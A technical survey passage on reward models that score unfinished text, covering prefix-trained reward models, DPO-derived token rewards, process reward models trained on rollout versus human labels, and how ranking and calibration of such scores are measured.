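Training alternates between the ordinary comparison loss on finished replies and a squared penalty for breaking this rule. The network scores every next token at once, so it runs once per token, while ARGS and PARGS ran their reward model ten times per token. With Llama 3.2 1B, the summaries had an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.46 for ARGS, and took 5 minutes to generate instead of about 30.

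The best completion is the right target only if the guidance will reliably find it. If the language model finishes the text unaided, choosing p gives an even chance of 6 or −6, and p′ is the better choice. A true maximum would also do little to separate good partial reasoning from bad, because almost any bad start can still lead to a correct answer if the next sentence retracts it.

The maximum is also hard to learn. It is taken over every token in the vocabulary, most of which never follow that prefix in the training data, and it is often set by a token whose score is overestimated. If 30,000 tokens had equal true scores and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimated score would be about 4 too high. The experiments show that FaRMA's scores steer generation well, but they don't test whether the scores match those of the best completions.

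### Making every token predict the final score

Nikulkov, who works at Meta, kept the average as the target. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the comparison loss. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the reply's final score, and the other is the squared difference between each token's score and the next token's score. Both treat the later score as a fixed target. These are the copied-outcome and bootstrapped targets from the previous section, except that the model's own final score replaces a grade.

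A prefix score is then the expected final score if the reply continues like those in the training data. In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the reply gives 10 where it should give 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow, while the ordinary model's scores fluctuate throughout.

The paper's headline result, a rise in accuracy on half-finished replies from 50% to 88.9%, compares different models. Qwen3-32B reached 88.9%, but its ordinary version already reached 60.1%. Within the same model, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on complete replies hardly changed, though heavier penalties reduce it. With the second penalty alone, at a hundred times the weight used in the main models, Llama's accuracy on complete replies fell from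 92.6% to 87.3%.

These figures also depend on the dataset. The pairs in Skywork, the main dataset, seem easy to tell apart early, since the same model was nearly as accurate from half a reply (88.9%) as from all of it (93.6%). When Nikulkov trained and tested on Anthropic's dialogue data instead, accuracy was 66.1% from half a reply and 72.5% from all of it. A model trained on Skywork and tested on those dialogues was 58.0% accurate from half a reply.

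Nikulkov also tested whether the scores equal the expected final scores. Early scores were too low for preferred replies and too high for rejected ones, but this would happen even with perfect forecasts, because the early text isn't enough to tell which reply will be preferred. A more informative test is whether the forecast's error is related to the forecast itself, since the two should be unrelated if forecasts are right on average. Prefixes with high scores tended to finish higher than forecast, so the scores weren't extreme enough. Even an exact forecast of the reward model's final score would include any error in that score.

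### Cutting at complete thoughts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded instead, in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, that an ordinary reward model stays accurate on unfinished text if the text stops between phrases. A language model's next-token predictions tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one, so the method ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token probabilities rises above a threshold. For one 7-billion-parameter model the threshold was 3.0, which, with natural logarithms, is the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

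The reward model scores the text up to the end of each new segment. The system keeps the segment if the score reaches a target. Otherwise, it either keeps the segment, with a probability that shrinks as the shortfall grows, or samples another. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward model's accuracy on these prefixes was closer to its accuracy on full replies than with the fixed-length segments and alternative scores that the researchers tried. The prefixes' scores also correlated more strongly with those of the full replies.

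This is consistent with the theorem, under which a network can give good prefix scores but isn't guaranteed to. It also doesn't directly conflict with the poor results above, which came from cutting replies at a fixed number of tokens or a fixed fraction of their length. Such cuts mostly fall in the middle of a sentence, and the reward model wasn't trained on text like that. A reply that stops after a complete thought looks like a short finished reply. Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops, and GPT-4 rated those replies slightly higher (7.80 against 7.66 out of 10), but the method took more computation. Ending segments on a complete thought therefore seems to matter more than using the entropy rule.

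They also suggest that at these points the reward model's score approximates the value of the prefix under the original language model. The evidence for this is weaker. A prefix is part of the full reply, so the scores of the two would correlate even if the reward model made no forecast. The researchers also found that longer prefixes score higher on average, and they raise the target as the text grows to allow for this. Averaged over a set of rollouts, true values would not rise like this, because the value of a prefix equals the average value of its continuations. Part of the rise could come from long replies scoring higher, but a score that treats each prefix as finished text would rise in the same way.

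That may be good enough for steering. When both methods used the same 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated this method's replies 6.28 and ARGS's 5.82, and this method generated 100 replies in 76 minutes, compared with 239 for ARGS. Prefix training still raised the average reward when Xie and colleagues substituted their own reward model in this method, from 2.74 to 3.01 with a 3-billion-parameter language model and from 3.35 to 3.40 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

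### Scores read from probability ratios

Another kind of reward model has no score head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, solves the RLHF formula for the reward. With τ = 1/β,

r(reply) = τ log [p(reply) / p_ref(reply)] + a constant for the prompt,

where p is the tuned model. DPO puts this expression into the comparison loss and trains the language model directly. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward splits into one term per token:

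τ log [p(token | prefix) / p_ref(token | prefix)].

If tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and τ is 1, that token contributes log 3, or about 1.1.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave the split a theoretical basis. In reinforcement learning, an optimal Q-function gives the value of taking an action and then continuing optimally. The paper proves that, for a fixed reference model, each assignment of rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and vice versa. A language model tuned with DPO can therefore serve as the optimal Q-function for some token-level reward. The theorem doesn't show that this reward credits the tokens that deserve it.

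In the ideal case, the sum of the terms up to a given token has a definite meaning. If the tuned model is exactly the reward-weighted version of the reference model, adding up all completions of a prefix gives

p(prefix) / p_ref(prefix) = E[e^(r/τ) | prefix] / Z,

where the average is over the reference model's completions and Z is the same for every prefix of the prompt. The sum is thus the logarithm of the tilted value, times τ, minus a constant. In the example of the two openings with τ = 1, p scores log(½e⁶ + ½e⁻⁶) = 5.3 and p′ scores 4, leaving out the constant. With τ = 10, p falls to 1.7 and p′ stays at 4. A small τ brings the score close to the best completion, and a large τ brings it close to the average.

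*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reasoning. Its "implicit PRM" learns from correct and incorrect final answers, and the ratios then provide a score for each step without further training. Adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no further improvement.

The weakness is that the training loss depends on the token terms only through their sum, S. The model's estimated probability that the answer is correct is σ(S), and for a correct answer the loss is −log σ(S). The slope of this loss with respect to each token's term is σ(S) − 1, the same for every token. At S = 0, each term gets an upward push of 0.5, including the terms for a mistake corrected later in the answer. A three-token answer with a total of 2 scores σ(2) = 0.88 whether its terms are 2, 0 and 0; 0, 0 and 2; or 5, −4 and 1. After the first token, however,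 the same formula gives 0.88, 0.50 and 0.99 respectively.

The division of a reply's total score among its tokens is weakly determined, but it isn't arbitrary in the way an ordinary reward model's prefix scores are. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so knowing the totals for every possible reply would determine the token terms. Real datasets contain only a few replies per prompt, so patterns that recur across many replies decide much of the division. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that these patterns can be formatting quirks that happen to accompany success.

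Nikulkov's comparison supports this middle position. The table gives the accuracy of picking the preferred reply from its first half, then from the whole reply.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Ratio model (DPO) | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% / 83.9% | 73.6% / 78.2% | 63.5% / 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% / 90.3% | 77.8% / 83.0% | 74.3% / 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% / 93.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 88.9% / 93.6% |
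| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% / 92.6% | 79.8% / 84.4% | 84.7% / 92.5% |

Without any training on prefixes, the ratio models are far more accurate than ordinary reward models on half a reply, and at small sizes they beat TCRM. They are clearly less accurate on whole replies, and their accuracy hardly improves with size.

### Training the ratio at every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the ratio but change its training target. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) averages the token terms up to each position and trains that average, at every position, to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This applies the copied-outcome recipe to a ratio instead of a value head. Under ideal conditions, the sigmoid of the average would be the probability that the policy that wrote the training answers reaches a correct answer from that prefix.

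The actual training did not meet those conditions. For each problem, the researchers sampled five answers, discarded the problem if all were correct or all were wrong, and otherwise kept one correct and one incorrect answer. A problem the model solves 20% of the time therefore contributes the same mix of answers as one it solves 80% of the time. They also added a margin that pushes the scores of correct and incorrect answers apart. They describe the result as a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones and do not claim that it is a calibrated probability.

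The main test was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. Average F1 was higher for IPVRM than for the implicit PRM with all four base models, rising from 25.4 to 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B, from 42.2 to 45.6 with Qwen3-8B, from 27.9 to 34.0 with Llama 3.2 1B, and from 30.0 to 38.3 with Llama 3.2 3B. When the same models picked the best of several finished answers, the improvement was 3.0 points with Qwen3-0.6B and at most 0.4 points with the others. This would be expected if the implicit PRM had learned to score whole answers well but divided those scores badly among the parts of each answer.

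A further experiment weighted early and late prefixes differently during training. With Qwen3-0.6B, emphasising early prefixes gave an F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for late ones. Emphasising late prefixes was better for picking finished answers to MATH-500 problems, with 46.5% accuracy compared with 43.1% for early ones.

IPVRM gives an imperfect measure of what each token contributed. In reinforcement learning, a token's credit is the change in the sum of the terms, whereas the success score depends on their average. For example, if the terms of a ten-token prefix average 0.5, they add up to 5. A next term of 0.2 raises the sum to 5.2 but lowers the average to 0.47. Before any rescaling, the token gets positive credit even though the predicted chance of success has fallen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the sum is not a difference in probability and call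 it a "local shaping signal".

They combined this signal with GRPO, which otherwise gives every token of an answer the same credit. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 14.5 to 16.3 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5 to 36.3 with Qwen3-8B, but only from 9.8 to 9.9 with Llama 3.2 3B. PRIME, a 2025 method that uses implicit PRMs in reinforcement learning and updates them as the policy changes, scored 15.2, 34.4 and 9.2 on the same models, beating plain GRPO only on the two Qwen models.

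*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) argues that a network that uses the same probabilities to model language and express rewards will do neither reliably. It therefore trains a separate model, Q-RM, to learn a token-level Q-function from preferences between whole answers. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning with Q-RM beat a reward model for finished answers on maths by 5.85 points with PPO and by 4.70 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. It also converged 12 times faster on GSM8K.

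In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Q-RM found wrong steps almost as well as IPVRM with three of the four base models. With Qwen3-0.6B, its F1 was 38.2, compared with 25.4 for the implicit PRM. But when trained using REINFORCE with Q-RM, Qwen3-0.6B scored 13.7 on the maths benchmarks and Qwen3-8B scored 33.4, no better than when trained using GRPO without token-level scores. Because REINFORCE and GRPO are different learning algorithms, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model.

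## Should a step's score measure its correctness or its prospects?

A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a reasoning text. Researchers use the name for networks trained to predict one of three things: whether the steps so far are valid, how likely the text is to end in a correct answer, or how much the latest step changed that likelihood.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward" to mean a score for a step's correctness and notes that other researchers use it for something closer to a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses it in the second sense, as does *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which scores computer programs and treats each function as a step.

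Suppose a model correctly answers the question "What is the remainder when 5^100 is divided by 7?" 60% of the time. The correct answer is 2. The table gives three possible first steps, with invented success rates.

| First step | Valid? | Value after the step | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25 leaves remainder 4, so 125 leaves remainder 6." | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| "25 leaves remainder 3." | No | 0.55 | −0.05 |
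| "5 × 5 = 25, 25 × 5 = 125, 125 × 5 = 625", with the aim of multiplying out the whole power | Yes | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The second step is wrong, but this model usually checks its arithmetic and recovers. A weaker model would build on the mistake and answer 5, so for that model the step might have a value near zero. The long multiplication contains no mistake, but 5^100 has 70 digits and the model will probably make a mistake before it finishes.

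A flawed step can also lead to the right answer without being corrected. If the exponent were 101, a solution that carried the false remainder to the end would answer 3, which happens to be correct.

### Labels from people and labels from rollouts

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Both led to similar final-answer accuracy on school maths, but the models needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well.

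For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) then collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of some 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct.

*Math-Shepherd*, also from 2023, replaced the annotators with completions sampled from the end of each step, and labeled the step based on how many reached the known answer. Its dataset has about 445,000 solutions and 4 million step labels. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) estimates that the labels took about 36 million completions.

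Rollouts can provide a soft label, which is the Monte Carlo value, or a hard label, which is usually 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. The hard label is biased upwards as an estimate of the true value. If the true value is p, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^8.

If a prefix leads to a correct answer with probability p = 0.1, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 57% of the time, and the prefix is labeled "good". Extra sampling makes this bias worse, raising the figure to 99.9% with 64 rollouts. Mistakes in the other direction are common on hard problems. If a valid step leaves the model with only a 2% chance of success, all eight rollouts fail 85% of the time, and the step is labeled "bad".

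A network that learns perfectly from hard labels predicts 1 − (1 − p)^8. This rises whenever p does, so the network is still a value model, but on a distorted scale. Its prediction passes one half when p reaches 0.083. If developers treat scores below one half as errors, they will flag any step from which the policy succeeds less than about one time in twelve, whether the step is wrong or the problem is just hard.

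### Do rollout labels teach a model to find errors?

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team argue that rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution, measure a step's prospects rather than its correctness. They first trained process reward models (PRMs) in the usual way. They gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and sampled eight rollouts from every step. The resulting models were worse at finding errors than one trained on the much smaller PRM800K dataset. They attribute this to the rollout labels, because a PRM should judge the current step, while training on what may happen later produces a value model.

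Their main test was ProcessBench, the first-error benchmark from the previous section. People marked the errors in its roughly 3,400 solutions. The problems range from school maths (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

The researchers compared sources of labels using the same 7-billion-parameter base model. For one set of labels, they asked a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step directly. The table also gives the average accuracy when each PRM picked one of eight solutions, and the share of flawed solutions with correct answers in which it found the first error.

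| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found despite correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is better controlled because both were used to label the same solutions, but the judge was a large model and its labels pass on some of its knowledge of maths.

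The results by difficulty support the value-model explanation. Rollout labels gave a higher F1 than the judge's labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but a lower one on Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1). A model rarely fails an easy problem after a valid start, so a low value there is good evidence of a mistake. On hard problems, valid starts often fail too, so a low value is weaker evidence. The model trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels reported errors in 59% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13% for the model trained on human labels.

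Testing a process reward model (PRM) by having it pick the best of eight solutions hides this weakness, because the test rewards only correct final answers. Zhang and colleagues examined solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer. They found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects such solutions can therefore score lower on this test.

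The best way to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. If the values after three steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, their product is 0.4, even though the last value, which already takes the whole text into account, means the solution is certain to be correct. When the Qwen team trained a model on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples, its best-of-8 accuracy was 64.1% using the lowest step score, 65.9% using the product and 66.7% using the last score. Training on human labels reversed the order, with 65.6% for the lowest score, 64.9% for the product and 64.7% for the last score. Majority voting among the eight answers reached 66.2%, so the rollout-trained model beat it only when the researchers treated its scores as values and used the last one.

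When the researchers made the rule for hard labels stricter, requiring all eight rollouts to succeed instead of at least one, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5. A stricter rule catches more flawed steps that the model can recover from, but it also rejects more valid steps in hard problems. In the example above, the flawed step has a value of 0.55 and the valid multiplication has a value of 0.10, so no cutoff can accept the valid step and reject the flawed one.

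It helped to keep only solutions where the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the first error. In the largest run, this cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million and raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, but only to 49.3 with soft ones. Soft labels still teach the network to give valid steps different scores depending on how hard the rest of the problem is.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the correctness of a step shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They compared hard rollout labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K, and each model's labels matched between 61% and 67% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1% of the human labels, while a maths model with 1.5 billion matched 65.5%.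 Better models make fewer mistakes after a valid step, but they can also recover from more invalid ones.

To remove some of these repairs, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful rollout. If the rollout reached the answer by explicitly revising the step being scored, they counted it as a failure. This raised one model's agreement with the human labels from 61.0% to 71.0%, and a PRM trained on corrected labels had an F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. Valid steps followed by failure are harder to identify, because failed rollouts don't show that the step was sound. For these, the researchers replaced labels that the trained PRM strongly disagreed with and retrained it, over several rounds, which raised F1 to 57.4.

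### Scoring the change

Developers can also use changes in a value-like score to flag errors. On ProcessBench, Nikulkov counted a step as correct if the change in the reward model's score over that step was above a threshold. But the score can also drop when the model chooses a valid but unpromising method, as with the long multiplication.

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2025) builds a link between correctness and value into the training loss. A Q-value is the value of taking a given step. The loss pushes scores up along a run of correct steps and puts incorrect steps below them. This method needs only the order of the scores, but it assumes that correct steps improve the prospects of success, and a correct step that leads to a dead end does not.

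*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) uses the change as a reward called the process advantage. It measures the change under a second policy, the "prover", which may differ from the policy that writes the text. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, give the full score of a step as

V_π(after) + α [V_μ(after) − V_μ(before)],

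where π is the policy that writes the text, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the progress term.

If the prover were the same as the writing policy, the score would be

(1 + α) V_π(after) − α V_π(before).

All the candidates for the next step have the same "before" value, so the progress term would not change their order. A different prover can provide new information about which step helps, but it must be neither too strong nor too weak. A prover that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, will do so after good and bad steps alike.

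One way to make a prover is to give the current policy several attempts and keep the best, and Zhou and colleagues describe the method as using the best of four. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of four succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^4. Suppose one step leads to a success rate of 0.05 and another to 0.15. With four attempts, the rates become 0.19 and 0.48, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.29. The order of the two steps stays the same, but the difference between them has a larger effect on the total score.

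Lee and colleagues compared process-advantage labels with rollout values on the same 80,000 solutions, using a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model as the prover. Process-advantage labels raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 27.7 to 36.6 but required generating 2.4 times as much text. Their alternative method scores a step by how much it raises a model's log-probability of the correct answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. This method does not need rollouts from every step, and it reduced the generated text by 98%. On PRMBench, another test of error detection, it scored 58.8, compared with 49.6 for process-advantage labels and 38.8 for rollout values.

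Zhou and colleagues measure progress from the start of the problem. The "gain" of a prefix p for a model s on problem x is

g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) − q_s(x, ∅),

where q_s(x, p) is the model's success rate with the prefix and q_s(x, ∅) its success rate from scratch. The gain is therefore the sum of all the changes in value since the prompt. A prefix worth 0.9 on a problem that the model solves 88% of the time has a gain of only 0.02, while one worth 0.4 on a problem that it solves 5% of the time has a gain of 0.35.

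The researchers estimated gains with six small "student" models, each of which wrote eight continuations per prefix. They rescaled each student's gains, averaged them, and used the results to label 280,000 pairs of prefixes for a comparison loss. In beam search with Qwen2.5-3B writing the solutions and 100 candidates per stage, their scorer reached 78.0% on MATH-500, compared with 69.2% for a standard PRM and 66.0% for a model trained by the Q-value ranking method.

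These results don't show that gain is a better target than value. Both prefixes in a training pair belong to the same problem, so the success rate from scratch cancels:

g_s(x, p₁) − g_s(x, p₂) = q_s(x, p₁) − q_s(x, p₂).

Each student thus ranks the pair by ordinary value. The improvement more likely comes from averaging several students, comparing prefixes within a problem, or the choice of loss. The results also do not show that prospects are a better guide than correctness, because the standard PRM in the comparison learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, not from human judgements of validity.

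A further experiment shows that a step's prospects still depend on which model continues the solution. Zhou and colleagues found that the scorer chose better among solutions by Llama 3.1 8B when they gave the weaker students more weight, and among solutions by Qwen2.5-32B when they gave the stronger students more weight.

### Errors that never heal

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, return to correctness, but apply it to the whole prefix. Their label y is 1 if the prefix contains a logical error and 0 if it doesn't. Every longer prefix contains the same error, so

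y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps).

The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so predicting it for every prefix is the same as finding the first error, which ProcessBench tests. The definition also removes the need to decide whether a step is "correct" when it follows logically from an earlier mistake.

Their training method uses only the grade of the final answer. It assumes that an incorrect answer means at least one faulty prefix and a correct answer means none. The network predicts an error probability pₜ for each prefix and combines them into one prediction for the solution:

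p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α).

A large α makes p̂ close to the average of the probabilities, and a small α makes it close to the highest. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, p̂ is 0.52 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Taking only the highest probability follows the definition most directly, but in practice the network learned to predict almost no error until the final step, because the last prefix alone is enough to grade the solution. The weighted sum gives every prefix some of the training signal.

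Jia and colleagues trained on the solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset but discarded its rollout labels. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 when they trained on the rollout labels and 38.1 with Q-value rankings. They had chosen α using the benchmark's MATH problems, which gives their method a small advantage. Their score is still well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from human labels with a base model of the same size.

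Part of the gap probably comes from the assumption about final answers, which fails whenever a flawed solution reaches the correct answer. To test this, the researchers trained on human-checked solutions, keeping only a label for whether each solution contained an error. They then replaced up to 20% of the error-free solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But flawed reasoning is more common than 20% on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen team found it in 43.4% of solutions with correct answers.

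The definition also needs adjusting for models that correct themselves. If a model writes that 25 leaves remainder 3 and then retracts it, every later prefix still contains the false statement. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted statements and judging only the derivation that the model currently relies on. The error probability could then fall after a correction. They do not test this extension, which would require a reliable way to tell which statements the model has retracted.

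### Oversight, search and training

Someone who wants to know whether a piece of reasoning is sound needs a score for validity. A high value doesn't prove the reasoning is sound, as the example with the exponent 101 shows, and a low value may only mean that the problem is hard. Finding the first error also shows a reviewer where to look. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists first-error benchmarks outside maths, some for logical reasoning and a broader one that covers physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

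A search should rank prefixes by their value under the policy that will continue the text. If the aim is a correct final answer, the flawed prefix with a value of 0.55 is a better choice than the valid one with a value of 0.10. Ranking by the change in value gives the same order when all candidates extend the same prefix, but it can rank them wrongly when they don't. For example, a step that raises one attempt from 0.2 to 0.5 adds more value than a step that raises another from 0.7 to 0.75, but the search should keep the second attempt. If the reasoning itself matters, the search also needs a validity check.

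Reinforcement learning has to give each step credit for its own contribution, so the change in value is a better target than the value itself. If a step lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.8, rewarding the 0.8 would give the step credit for the work done before it. But rewarding the change in value also rewards an unsound step that makes a correct final answer more likely. Developers who want a model to reason soundly therefore have to reward validity separately, with a scorer that the policy can't easily exploit.

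## How accurate are the predictions, and are they calibrated?

A value model can be accurate in two ways. It can rank prefixes correctly, giving higher scores to the more promising ones, and it can be calibrated, meaning that its scores match actual success rates, so about 70% of the prefixes scored 0.7 succeed. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, halving every score from a calibrated model keeps the ranking but makes the probabilities wrong.

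### Measuring ranking and calibration

Xu and colleagues measured their probes with AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction f and the outcome R:

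Brier = (1/n) Σ (f − R)².

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of predictions with groups of outcomes. It sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average prediction in bin b − success rate in bin b|.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, and one response to the hard question is. Every response to the easy question gets a score of 1, and every response to the hard question gets a score of 0. The other rows of the table show the results of different scores.

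| Scores | AUC, all 20 responses | AUC within each question | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) and 0 (hard) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, the true success rates | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 for every response | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 if correct, 0.4 if incorrect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Predicting 0.5 for every response gives a perfect ECE because half of the responses are correct, but it doesn't distinguish the correct responses from the incorrect ones. The Brier score reflects this weakness because it rewards predictions that are informative as well as calibrated. The predictions in the last row separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly but have the worst ECE in the table.

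Reward models trained on comparisons are poorly calibrated, as expected, because their loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used the sigmoid function to convert the scores of one such model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, into probabilities. The model predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

### Hard problems and bad attempts

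The AUC of 0.90 in the table comes entirely from telling the easy question from the hard one. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the overall figure as a mixture:

AUC(overall) = λ AUC(within problems) + (1 − λ) AUC(between problems),

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 18 out of 100. If a test has only one attempt per problem, λ is 0, so even a very high AUC can't show that the score distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Within a problem, any predictor that sees only the question scores exactly 0.5.

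*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tested predictors that read the record of a coding agent's run and forecast whether it would fail. Across all runs, their AUC was 0.62 to 0.63, while a score for the issue's difficulty, which ignores the run, reached 0.92. Among runs on the same issue, the predictors' AUC was 0.60 to 0.61. Predicting failure only from which model produced the run gave 0.72, and adding a predictor's score didn't improve this.

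Pooling results from different models can also inflate AUC. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a forecast that used each agent's ability but assigned every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715.

### A critic tested at every length

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of ranking on unfinished text in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic on 563,200 graded attempts at maths problems while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO. The critic's target at every token was the attempt's final grade. They then froze the critic and used it to score prefixes of 1,024 attempts, eight at each of 128 problems. The within-problem figures come from the 46 problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts.

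| Tokens seen | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Within-problem AUC, unfinished attempts only | Share of score variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.521 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.700 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 90.5% |

After 256 tokens, the critic's scores measure almost nothing except how hard the problem is. They predict success very well overall, but barely better than chance among attempts at the same problem. A developer who used the overall AUC to justify dropping the lower-scoring of two attempts at one problem at this point would be choosing nearly at random.

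The early figures may be low because the attempts don't differ much yet, rather than because the critic is bad. Suppose that after 1,024 tokens, half of the attempts at a problem have a true value of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A model that predicted these values exactly would have a within-problem AUC of only 0.60, the same as the critic's. Measuring how far the critic falls short of exact prediction would require sampling many endings from each prefix, and this test used only one.

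Some of the later improvement probably comes from identifying attempts that will reach the 5,120-token limit. Attempts that hit such a limit were rarely correct. In a larger test on whole attempts, the critic's within-problem AUC was 0.837. It fell to 0.746, still well above chance, when Li and colleagues counted only attempts that finished before the limit. Ranking shorter attempts first gave 0.583.

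The critic's calibration was much less stable than its ranking. Between training steps 200 and 300, its overall AUC on whole attempts rose from 0.923 to 0.930, while the share of scores outside 0 to 1 rose from 4% to 56%. Scores can fall outside that range because a plain value head is not constrained to output a probability. The best cutoff for separating correct from incorrect attempts moved from 0.46 to 1.08. With a fixed cutoff of 0.52, the share of accepted attempts that were correct fell from 80% to 54%.

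### Where process reward models overestimate

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether process reward models (PRMs) give accurate probabilities by comparing their scores with success rates from rollouts. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per question, then eight continuations from every prefix of their own solutions. The main PRM was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, at the time the best small open PRM on PRMBench.

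The predicted scores were too high nearly everywhere. On MATH-500, the average squared error against the measured success rates ranged from 0.10 with Qwen2.5-7B to 0.24 with Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest of the six models. Noise in the measured rates can't explain errors of this size, since with eight rollouts it adds at most 0.25/8, or about 0.03. On AIME problems the errors were mostly larger, and the largest was 0.41, with the reasoning model R1-Qwen-7B. Overestimates accounted for 0.40 of that 0.41.

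Part of the reason is that the Qwen team filtered the training labels in a way that teaches the PRM to judge whether the steps so far are correct more than whether the solution will reach the right answer. On AIME problems, solutions that start correctly often still end in a wrong answer.

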